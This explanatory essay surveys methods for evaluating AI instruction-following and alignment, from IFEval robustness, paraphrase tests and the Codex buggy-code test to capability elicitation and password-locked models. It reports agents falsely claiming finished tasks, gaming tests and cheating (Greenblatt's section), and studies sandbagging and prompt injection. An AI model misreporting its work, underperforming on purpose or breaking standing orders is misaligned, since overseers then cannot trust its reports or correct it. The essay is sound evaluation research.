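Agents also read web pages, emails and files, any of which may contain commands from outsiders. OpenAI's new list of risks has a separate category for manipulation by third parties. It also merges two older categories, misaligned goals and execution errors, into failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept those two apart, which seems right for diagnosing disobedience. An agent that mistakes a planted command for its user's has a different fault from one that recognises that the command came from an outsider and follows it anyway.

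### Instructions that stay in force

Lemkin's code freeze was a standing instruction, meaning that it applied to every later action and no single action could complete it. The chance of a violation therefore grows over a long job, and it depends more on how many occasions the agent has to break the freeze than on how many hours it works. If an agent keeps a freeze for a week but never has a reason to edit code, that is very little evidence that it follows such instructions reliably.

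The order can also be missing from the agent's prompt. Prompts have a maximum length, so scaffolds often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the freeze, the model can't take it into account, and the fault lies in the scaffold or in whatever wrote the summary. Later requests can also make it unclear whether the order still applies. If Lemkin had asked the agent during the freeze to fix a broken login page, he might have been lifting the freeze for that page, or he might have forgotten about it. An evaluator has to decide in advance which reading is correct, or give the agent credit for asking him which he meant.

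Checking the finished work isn't enough either. An agent that edits the code and then restores it breaks the freeze but leaves the files as they were, so the evaluator needs a log of the agent's actions. The log must also cover the actions of any other agents or scripts the agent started. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's revised Spec adds a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

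### Checking by program and by judgement

The easiest instructions to test are those that a program can check. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or an answer in JSON, a standard data format. A program counts the words or inspects the format, so nobody has to judge the answers. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, which leaves newer models almost no room to show improvement.

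IFEval measures compliance with the literal wording, so 400 words of nonsense satisfy a request for at least 400 words. Each prompt is a single request, so IFEval doesn't test whether a model keeps following an instruction later in a conversation. A model can also pass by accident. If it writes 600 words whatever the user asks, it will satisfy "at least 400" every time without using the number.

Evaluators usually write a rubric to test whether a response does what the speaker meant. For the shortened report, the rubric might require that the response keep the finding about costs and add no new facts. A person or another language model then marks the response on each point. The score depends on how the evaluator combines the marks. A response that meets nine criteria out of ten gets 90% if the evaluator averages the marks and zero if the evaluator requires all ten. A rubric covers only the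 implicit intentions that its writer thought of.

Marking the responses can also introduce errors. Human markers are slow and don't always agree. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models used as judges may favour models with a similar design or similar training data. If a judge misreads an instruction in the same way as the model it is marking, it will mark the mistaken response as correct.

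OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with Model Spec Evals, a suite meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a few scenarios. OpenAI regards the results as evidence of real and broad improvement from model to model, though a small part of the apparent gain comes from measuring older models against newer rules. OpenAI admitted in March 2026 that its production models did not fully match the Spec, and Constantin reports the same admission in October.

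A test of conflicting instructions gives the model two orders that it can't obey together, such as a developer's order to answer only in English and a user's request for French. The evaluator needs a ranking like OpenAI's to know which answer is correct. If the model should follow the developer in every item, a model that ignores users will get full marks, so the test also needs items in which the model should follow the user, and some in which nothing conflicts.

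Such tests can also be too easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way, so they don't show what to do in a hard case. A conflict test made of such examples would have the same problem. OpenAI's simulated workplaces tested ambiguous instructions, so GPT-6 Astra's clean record there doesn't show how it handles two clear instructions that conflict.

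### Ten versions of one request

Dong and colleagues tested whether a high IFEval score would survive small changes to the prompts. They took 48 prompts that specify a length and varied the number from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, asking for "at least", "at most" or "around" each number. They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to one small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that its success was very sensitive to the number. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though the second limit is more lenient.

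For the main study they used a language model to write nine "cousins" of each of the 541 IFEval prompts, three by each of these methods:

- **Rephrasing.** The request stays the same in other words.
- **Distractor.** The prompt gains a further, compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the program does not check.
- **Reconfiguration.** The constraint or the task changes slightly. "At least 400 words" might become "around 450 words".

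A second language model, with the scoring code in its prompt, looked for cousins that the code would score incorrectly. In trials, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed cousins.

The score, reliable@k, is defined for each group of k prompts:

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise

The evaluator then averages over the groups. Reliable@k uses k different prompts, whereas pass^k repeats one prompt k times. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open-source, on the full groups of ten prompts. By default, they had the models always choose the most probable token, so most of the variation should come from the prompts rather than chance.

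GPT-5 had the highest score, 78.4%, which is 18.3% below its IFEval accuracy in relative terms. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The last column of this table, added for comparison, gives the score each model would get if its chance of passing each prompt equaled its IFEval accuracy and its failures were independent.

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 | If failures were independent |
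|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

All four models did better than they would have if their failures were independent, so the failures must cluster in particular groups. Requiring ten passes instead of one lowers the score of any imperfect model, especially a weak one, even if the cousins are no harder than the originals. So a drop of 61.8% doesn't mean that small changes of wording make a model 61.8% worse at following instructions.

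The results for smaller groups are easier to interpret. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and for 90.4% of all prompts it passed both the original and all three rephrasings. So for about one request in eighteen, it passed the original but failed at least one equivalent rephrasing. The figure fell to 86.5% with distractors and 88.7% with reconfigured prompts. Some of the reconfigured requests are harder, since a 900-word article meets a request for at least 400 words but not one for around 450. Scoring on the distractor prompts is lenient, by contrast, because it doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the added constraint.

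The new score does provide information that accuracy doesn't. Among the open-source models, Gemma-3-27B came 17th on IFEval with 84.3% but 7th on reliable@10 with 61.6%. Its reliable@10 score was less than two points below that of a model that had scored 91.3% on IFEval. A customer whose staff phrase the same request differently might reasonably regard the two models as equally good.

### Questions asked another way

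In July 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reported similar instability in tests of knowledge and mathematics in *Same Question, Different Answers*. These tests contain questions, not instructions, so a failure means that the model got a fact or a sum wrong, not necessarily that it disregarded an instruction. The researchers reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models, again without random sampling. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing.

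The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across the rewordings. Each result is a label such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The rate exceeded 23% in two cases, both with very small models. GPT-4.1's rate ranged from about 3% on school mathematics to 14% on obscure facts.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. For example, on a set of harder mathematics problems, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a majority-vote accuracy 4.7 points lower than on the original wording, but its mismatch rate was 23.3%. If every mismatch was a switch between right and wrong, about 14% of answers went from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right.

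Lunardi and colleagues did a larger and simpler version of this experiment in 2025, with 34 models and about 265,000 rewordings of multiple-choice questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Testing with a single wording is therefore acceptable for deciding which of two models is better, but it gives a poor estimate of how often either will fail.

Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model answers a question correctly in at least one wording, and how often in all of them. They interpret the first figure as the limit of what the model knows, although a model that varies its guesses will sometimes be right by luck. As a partial remedy, they had models reword each question for themselves before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers on obscure facts. But the change made GPT-3.5 worse for most users, because it declined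 to answer far less often and its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, while its share of correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%.

### Stability without reading

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the behavior of a system that ignores it. A program that returns the same 450-word article about sleep whatever anyone types will satisfy every rephrasing of a request for an article about sleep. OpenAI gives a related reason why its models depart from the Spec: a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

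Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found this problem in vision-language-action policies, models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The standard simulated test, LIBERO, has four suites of ten tasks. Developers usually train and test a policy on the same fixed sentence for each task, so a good score shows little about how the policy would respond to a user's own words.

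A policy called OpenVLA completed 85.6% of tasks in one suite when the instructions were worded in the familiar way and 47.6% when they were paraphrased. Two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, lost little or nothing on most suites. They might have understood the paraphrases, or they might not have been using the instructions at all.

To find out, Li and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for a different task. They kept the scene the same and still counted success as completing the original task, so a policy that succeeded had not needed the instruction. Other researchers had tried leaving the instruction blank, but a policy may behave oddly when the text is missing, whereas a wrong instruction is an ordinary sentence of the kind it knows. From the two success rates they calculate a "language share":

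language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

OpenVLA's success rate on the suite above fell from 85.6% to 2.4% with the wrong instruction, so its language share was 97%. OpenVLA-OFT gave opposite results on different suites. In the Goal suite, where ten different tasks share one scene, it never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction. In the Object suite, it still fetched the original object 96% of the time when told to fetch another one, because it could identify the task from the scene alone.

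| Policy | Suite | Language share | Effect of one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97% | −38.0 points |
| OpenVLA, after training on paraphrases | Spatial | 97% | +2.0 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 2% | No clear effect |
| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 point |

The retrained OpenVLA relies on its instruction and copes with new wordings, while OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite would fetch much the same object whatever instruction it received. The last column alone makes them look equally dependable. Across all twelve combinations of policy and suite, paraphrases clearly hurt performance only where the language share was high, though a high share did not always lead to harm, as π0.5 shows.

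The retraining used the same demonstrations with 210 different phrasings in place of the ten fixed sentences. Otherwise identical training on the old sentences still left a loss of 32 points, so the variety of wording made the difference. The improvement carried over to phrasings that were not in the training data. Running OpenVLA on three paraphrases at once and choosing the most central of the three movements worked much less well, with a success rate of 53.2%. Combining outputs removes random variation, but not an error that all the paraphrases share.

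The language share is an upper bound, because a wrong instruction can distract a policy that would otherwise have worked out the task from the scene. It also shows only that the words affect what the robot does. To show that the robot follows the new instruction, a researcher would have to check whether it carried out the other task in a scene where that was possible. These results also come only from simulation.

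A test of instruction-following therefore needs both changes that should alter the behaviour and changes that should not. Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do a task has the same two parts. An evaluator using IFEval could run each prompt again without its constraint. Suppose 60% of a model's articles exceed 400 words when the prompt doesn't mention length, and 95% do when the user asks for more than 400 words. By the robot formula, only about 37% of the model's success depended on the request. The evaluator could also change 400 to 800 and see whether the articles get longer.

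The same reasoning applies to orders that forbid something. An agent that never edits code will pass every test of a code freeze, however the user words the order. So the evaluator should also lift the freeze and check that the agent goes back to work, or limit the freeze to one folder and check that the agent still edits code in the others.

Someone still has to decide which changes of wording preserve the meaning, which is difficult. For the robot study, one author checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved as equivalent and judged that 78 of them changed the task. Excluding those 78 made little difference to the measured losses. In a test with fewer paraphrases or smaller effects, including them might have changed the result, and the evaluator would then have blamed the policy for correctly following a different instruction.

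## Telling inability from unwillingness

A test of instruction-following records that a system failed, but usually not whether it lacked the skill to do what the instruction asked or had the skill and did something else. A system that lacked the skill needs more of it, but in the second case more skill may not help and may just make the system better at what it did instead.

### Trying and succeeding

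In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of alignment that depends on the difference between inability and unwillingness. Under his definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Christiano later settled on the name "intent alignment" because other people use "alignment" more broadly.

Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. Suppose the assistant books a table at a steakhouse, not knowing that their employer has given up meat. The booking is a mistake, but the assistant is as aligned as before. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. He accepted that the idea stops making sense for very weak systems, such as one that can't recognise its operator or communicate with them.

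The definition splits the work of building a safe AI into motivation (getting the system to try to help) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). In the discussion beneath Christiano's essay, supporters contrasted this with first defining exactly what the AI should aim at, perhaps by finding a formula for human values, and then building something that optimises it. That approach requires someone to understand human values before anyone can safely start optimising. An AI that is trying to help would try to learn about those values itself, so on Christiano's split much of the work of understanding them falls under competence.

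One critic thought this a drawback because it makes some crucial problems look less urgent than they are. An AI that sincerely tries to help could still give people more power than they are ready for, or persuade them with moral arguments that are wrong. Another critic argued that a well-meaning system with a false belief about the world could carry out a sophisticated plan that ends in catastrophe. Defenders replied that a system trying to help would check with its user before taking irreversible actions, and that if it could predict the user's objection and went ahead anyway, it wasn't aligned. But the system might fail to predict the objection, or someone might have manipulated the user into agreeing. Which actions count as irreversible also depends on what the user cares about. The critics seem right that good intentions don't guarantee safety, though Christiano never said they did.

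Inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour, poses a harder problem for measuring intent alignment. If the program's assumptions about human behaviour are wrong, it may infer a completely wrong goal and pursue it. It could then be described as trying to help but mistaken about what the person wants, or as trying to do something else, and its code doesn't obviously favour either description.

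### A test with buggy code

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried to make the definition testable by experiment. They studied OpenAI's first Codex model, which completes computer programs. They found it unclear whether such a model has intentions, but thought it better described as trying to continue the text it is given than as trying to help the user. If so, it should follow buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could write correct code.

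They call a model misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and the model is both

1. capable of outputting A, and
2. capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

"Capable" includes abilities that don't show in ordinary use. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, altering its internals, or using any other technique that draws on an ability it already has. It also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires this one. Like Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, this definition concerns what the model would do if something directed it at the task.

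Chen and colleagues' experiment used 158 programming problems, each a short description of a function that the model has to write. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a subtly wrong solution. One of these solutions should list the planets between two given planets, but it works only if the first planet is the one nearer the Sun. Given Earth and Mercury, it returns nothing instead of Venus.

They then gave Codex each of the 158 problems preceded by three other solved problems, whose solutions were either all correct or all subtly buggy. In some runs they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

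Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The added line helped a little but didn't remove the gap, and the gap was larger for larger models. With no examples in the prompt, Codex also did significantly worse than after correct ones.

The user in this experiment wants correct code (A) and gets buggy code (B). Codex wrote better code when it was shown correct examples, so it could have done better here, which meets the first condition. Chen and colleagues assumed that the second condition was met because a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. That assumption is plausible, but the conclusion that Codex is misaligned depends on it as much as on the measurements.

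They also considered whether buggy examples might confuse the model so that it couldn't write good code after reading them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex learned from public code, which is full of similar mistakes, so the prompts wouldn't have been strange to it. The effect of size is another reason to doubt this explanation, since a larger model should be harder to confuse. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that larger models are better at recognising that buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. Shah liked the experiment because it shows on a small scale what many people fear from advanced AI, a system that knows how to do what we want but isn't motivated to do it.

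### What critics said about the test

Critics doubted that anyone could apply the clause about one task requiring another without looking inside the model. For example, a model that can tell whether any number is divisible by six may be unable to tell whether a number is divisible by three, even though the first task seems to require the second. The model might work out the remainder after division by six directly, so that it contains the information about divisibility by three but has no separate step it could use to answer a question about it.

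Defenders of the definition conceded that it needs some assumptions about a model's internal workings. They thought an approximate answer was good enough for safety, where the worry is that a model could use its knowledge in a plan to outsmart people who lack it. They also raised the possibility that an ability could affect a model's plans without being connected to its answers, much as people act on knowledge they can't put into words. Prompting and fine-tuning might then both fail to reveal it.

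Another objection was that users want code that is short and easy to read as well as correct, so a model that writes slightly buggier but much clearer code may be giving its user the best overall result it can. To show misalignment, an evaluator would have to show that the model could have produced a better overall result and could tell how the user weighs these qualities against each other. Defenders accepted this in principle. They suggested letting A stand for the answer the user would consider best and B for everything worse, though narrower categories such as "correct" and "buggy" are much simpler to study. The critic agreed that the Codex result would probably hold under the stricter standard, and it is hard to see what a user would gain from a function that omits Venus.

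The most basic objection was that a text predictor has no motives. A commenter on Shah's summary argued that such a model simulates whatever process produced the text, so continuing buggy code with buggy code is what its developers trained it to do. Shah replied that a model can lack the motivation to help without being motivated to do anything else. People say Google Maps "knows" about traffic without thinking it has goals. Shah also judged alignment by whether the model solves the user's problem, not by what it was trained for, and said that a failure can be misalignment even if it was obvious in advance.

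The commenter came to accept the word "misaligned" but still thought the lack of motives mattered. They argued that if larger predictors stay motiveless, people can redirect them by changing the prompt, whereas a predictor that had become an agent with its own goal would be much harder to trust. Shah agreed that the two cases would differ in future models and that nobody knew which to expect. The Codex test can't be used to tell which case applies either, because it was designed to work without researchers knowing whether a model has motives.

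### Bringing an ability out

To show that a model could have output A, evaluators look for conditions in which it does, a process called elicitation. They can reword the prompt, add worked examples to it, build a better scaffold or fine-tune the model on correct answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI systems, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless the elicitation is described. It cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than moving to a newer version of the model.

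Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described the need for elicitation in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Models would give up on a task, or ask the user a question when there was no user, and Barnes did not regard these as real limits of capability. METR worked around some such failures by hand. An early version of GPT-4 was very bad at using websites, but METR expected someone to build a tool for that soon, so a person acted as the browser, describing each page and clicking whatever the model asked for. The model then failed at other points, and those failures were much better evidence of inability than its trouble with websites.

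Helping a model this way risks giving it the ability the evaluator is looking for. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Barnes recommends a further safeguard against prompts that work only because they fit particular tasks. An evaluator with 50 tasks might use ten to find the best prompt and scaffold, then measure performance on the other 40.

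### Recovering a hidden ability

Elicitation methods are difficult to check because evaluators seldom know what a model could do under ideal conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. For the coding version of the experiment, they used a fairly good coding model with seven billion parameters and a much weaker model with one billion. They trained the stronger model to write good solutions when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate the weaker model's poor solutions when it didn't. Then they tried to get good solutions from the stronger model without the password. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

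The experiments covered 3,837 coding problems, along with mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty code. Fine-tuning the locked models on a single high-quality answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, and 512 examples worked little better than four. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. Performance on critiques also improved quickly, but stayed well below the score the models reached with the password.

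Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. This suggests the training made the models stop imitating the weaker model, rather than teaching them each subject separately.

The locked models did worse when the examples were poorer. With examples from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, they did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their full ability, however many examples they saw. This matters when a model's dangerous abilities exceed those of any available teacher.

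Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but a program can recognise one. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions and the researchers trained it on the best 64, repeating the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating the weaker model, which was so bad at the subject that the imitation almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

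Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these, because the researchers had just trained the model to use the strong behaviour, which probably made it easy to bring back. In a small separate experiment, unlocking models that had a password lock from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards. A model might also underperform on purpose to mislead its evaluators. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that imitate this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Training on one correct demonstration restored these models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

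### When elicitation fails

One success under suitable conditions shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do it under the conditions the evaluator tried. A prompt nobody thought of might have worked, or reinforcement learning may have had no successes to reinforce.

When an evaluator fails to elicit an ability, how strongly this suggests that the model lacks it depends on how good the search was. If the evaluator starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and the search would find it 80% of the time when it is there, a failed search lowers its probability from 50% to about 17%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 41%. Password-locked models are useful partly because they let evaluators estimate that detection rate, at least for abilities hidden in a similar way.

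Barnes told Filan that METR had no systematic way to be sure it hadn't missed some trick that would work very well. She would be more reassured by a set of training examples that the model could not learn to get right, for some skill that the dangerous task clearly requires, such as recognising that a strategy isn't working or that an earlier step was a mistake. But she said that, given enough examples, models usually learned to do about as well as people. She took some comfort from the fact that, after GPT-4's release, the public found fewer surprising abilities in it than METR had forecast.

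### Recovered or newly taught

Eliciting a capability through training doesn't prove that the model already had it, because the training may have taught the model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making behaviour the model could already reach more likely, and creation as adding to what it can reach. The training method doesn't show which has happened, because worked examples can teach new skills and reinforcement learning can merely amplify old ones.

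Chen and colleagues relied partly on the amount of data, reasonably assuming that a handful of examples cannot teach a difficult skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show that this assumption is less safe than it seems. They trained models on chess games but excluded one skill, replying to check, from what the models learned to predict. They then put the skill back and measured how much training the models needed to reach a set level. The most advanced of these models needed less than 1% of the data a new model needs, or 3–7.5% counting some preparatory steps that contained no examples of the skill.

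So by this standard, a skill that a model never trained on can look like one it had all along. Yet the models already knew something relevant before the extra training. One of them gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check, but where there were several legal replies, its favourite among them was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It could rank the legal replies without having learned that it had to get out of check. When Marosi and Antal replaced the real rule with an arbitrary one of equal difficulty, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data, which confirms that they had already learned something about the real one.

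Whether a model could already do a task or had to learn it is therefore a matter of degree. As models improved, they needed a smaller share of the data to learn a missing skill. Under a fixed rule such as "1% of the usual data counts as elicitation", more and more newly learned skills would therefore be misclassified as abilities that stronger models already had.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples don't cleanly separate elicitation from teaching, and proposes a measure of how much information a model takes in:

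EDL = Σ −log p_before(y_i) − Σ −log p_final(y_i)

Here p_before(y_i) is the probability the model assigned to the right answer y_i just before training on it, and p_final(y_i) is the probability the finished model assigns to the same answer. The difference is the predictive information that passed from the data into the model's parameters. A low figure would suggest that the model already had the ability. However, a short rule that the model lacked, such as having to get out of check, might also take very little information to teach.

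Whether a model already had a skill matters less for judging misuse, because a thief who can give a stolen model a dangerous skill with a few dozen examples can use it either way. It matters a great deal for the Codex test. If the model had to learn how to output A, it failed earlier because it lacked the skill.

### The dispute over sloppy work

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who had also worked on the password experiment, applied the idea of misalignment to everyday work in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that on large and difficult tasks, AI agents often skip the hard parts, stop early and report that they have finished. They also play down problems, and on very hard tasks they quite often cheat without clearly saying so. He suspects that the models learned to seek apparent success because training rewarded work that looked good to graders who couldn't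 easily check it. He doesn't think they are pursuing a secret plan.

Greenblatt's best evidence is how the agents answered when he questioned them about their work. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some new machines, and told him the task was done even though the script had reported errors. When the machines didn't work and he asked about it, the agent's answer showed that it had the information all along. In another case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. When he asked whether it had really made the change, it said it hadn't.

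The Codex test fits the first case well. The user would rather be told "the script failed" than "the task is done". The agent was able to report the failure, since it did so when asked, and the question didn't give away the answer. It is hard to believe the agent couldn't tell that a user would want to know. Other cases are much less clear, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

| What the agent did | Sign that it could have done better | Sign of a limit of skill |
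|---|---|---|
| Reported a failed set-up as finished | It described the failure when asked | Very little |
| Presented a dataset whose questions gave away part of the answer | It found the flaw at once when asked about problems | It may not look for flaws unless someone asks |
| Replaced a task's constraints with easier ones | It sometimes mentioned the change | It may not have understood why the constraints mattered |
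| Avoided testing a whole program | It wrote narrower tests that were likely to pass | It may have poor judgement about how to test software |

An agent's answer when asked is also weaker evidence than it appears. A question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" suggests that something is missing, and Greenblatt once had an agent ask him repeatedly where the problem was when there was none. An evaluator could check for this by asking the same question after finished tasks too. If the agent reports gaps in 95 of 100 unfinished tasks and 5 of 100 finished ones, it can evidently tell them apart. If it reports gaps in 95 and 90, it is mostly agreeing with what the question implies.

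A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked how anyone can tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it, and added that knowing one's own limits is a capability that current models largely lack. Rabanser and colleagues' results support this, since the most accurate agent they tested was hardly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. If an agent can't recognise that an argument is weak or an experiment is badly designed, its confident report is an honest mistake in Christiano's sense. The failed script is different, because seeing the error messages took no judgement.

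Long tasks raise the same problem as the buggy prompts did for Codex. Agents tended to stop early after they had done a lot of work or filled much of their context window. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a context window of a million tokens, this often began at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The agent may have been able to finish the job in principle, but not with so much text in its context. Greenblatt found that it helped to split up the work and give the rest to a fresh copy. This result shows that the model could do the remaining parts, but not that the original copy could have done them at that point. It also doesn't explain why the agent reported that it had finished.

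*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* also attributes many other failures to misalignment. It argues that models invent facts because training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know", which any model can say. The essay also points out that a coding agent is capable of not deleting files, but this isn't enough to show misalignment, because the agent also has to know which files the user wants to keep. The essay acknowledges that an agent may not understand what its user wants, and such an agent fails the second condition of the Codex test.

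A reader of the essay objected that if every departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, then so is every bug in ordinary software. The Codex test partly answers this. A buggy program has no latent ability to do the job correctly, so its failure doesn't count as misalignment, whereas the agent that hid the failed script had everything it needed to report the failure.

The two explanations of sloppy work also lead to different predictions. If agents oversell because they can't judge their own work, the problem should shrink as they get better at judging it. If they oversell because training rewards appearing successful, the problem should last longest where graders are easiest to fool, even as the agents become more skilled. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 doesn't settle which explanation is right. The newer model left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but Greenblatt attributes this mostly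 to its longer prompts. It also cheated more, but he had begun giving it harder tasks. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. He thought it very likely to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

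## Measuring tendencies and separating them from random error

Greenblatt's complaint about sloppy work is a claim about what agents tend to do, and a tendency can't be scored the way an ability can. More ability never makes success at a task less likely, so a better mathematician is at least as likely as a worse one to add two numbers correctly. But an assistant can have too little caution and answer questions it knows nothing about, or too much and withhold answers it has.

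### Success within a band

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a formula that allows for both kinds of failure. They use "propensities" for systematic tendencies such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. Each task has a band of levels of the trait, and a system is likeliest to succeed if its own level lies within the band:

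P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Here σ(x) is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is the system's level of the trait, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first σ is close to zero when θ is far below the band, and the second when θ is far above it. The steepness a′ determines how sharply success falls off at the edges. If r is half the width of the band and a is the steepness for a very wide one, then

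a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The factor A makes the curve peak at exactly 1, however narrow the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain why using a model that favours red or blue and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference for red does no harm. The first task has the narrower band, but a model that prefers blue gets both right every time.

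Another of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, $15. On their scale of risk aversion, negative numbers mean risk-seeking, and the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. Only extreme recklessness makes a model take the long shot, but mild timidity is enough to make it settle for the $10. With a = 1, the steepness comes to 1.65 and A to 1.08, which gives these chances of success:

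| Risk aversion (θ) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

The curve peaks in the middle of the band, so a slightly risk-seeking model does better than one at 0, which is indifferent to risk. This is odd, because a model that is indifferent to risk should always choose the best average payout. The curve's symmetry causes this effect, which probably does little harm when an evaluator combines many questions.

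If a task has no upper limit, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for latent ability. Ability is therefore the special case in which having too much of a trait is impossible.

Evaluators estimate a model's level of a trait as they would an ability, from its pattern of successes and failures. A model that succeeds on questions with an upper limit of 2 and fails on those with an upper limit of 0 probably has a level near 1. Questions on which the trait makes no difference don't help with this estimate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish them from questions that require neutrality, such as those calling for an unbiased decision, for which the band is narrow and centred on zero.

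### Tests on four traits

They tested the formula on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each trait they prepared about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would seldom come from lack of skill. GPT-4.1 set the band for each question by following a written rubric. Twelve language models then answered the questions under seven system prompts, ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other, and once with no such prompt.

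For most combinations of model and trait, the measured level followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. GPT-4o was harder to shift on introversion, where the correlation was 0.60. With no prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

These correlations show that the method can detect a tendency researchers have deliberately induced. However, a model that gambles because it was prompted to is following an instruction, so the correlation partly measures instruction-following. Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when it was prompted to be less prudent. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could not tell whether it resisted the prompt or was not capable enough to follow it. The estimates can also become unreliable at the extremes. Under the strongest prompt for prudence, o1's estimate was −13.68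 ± 393 on a scale meant to run from −3 to 3.

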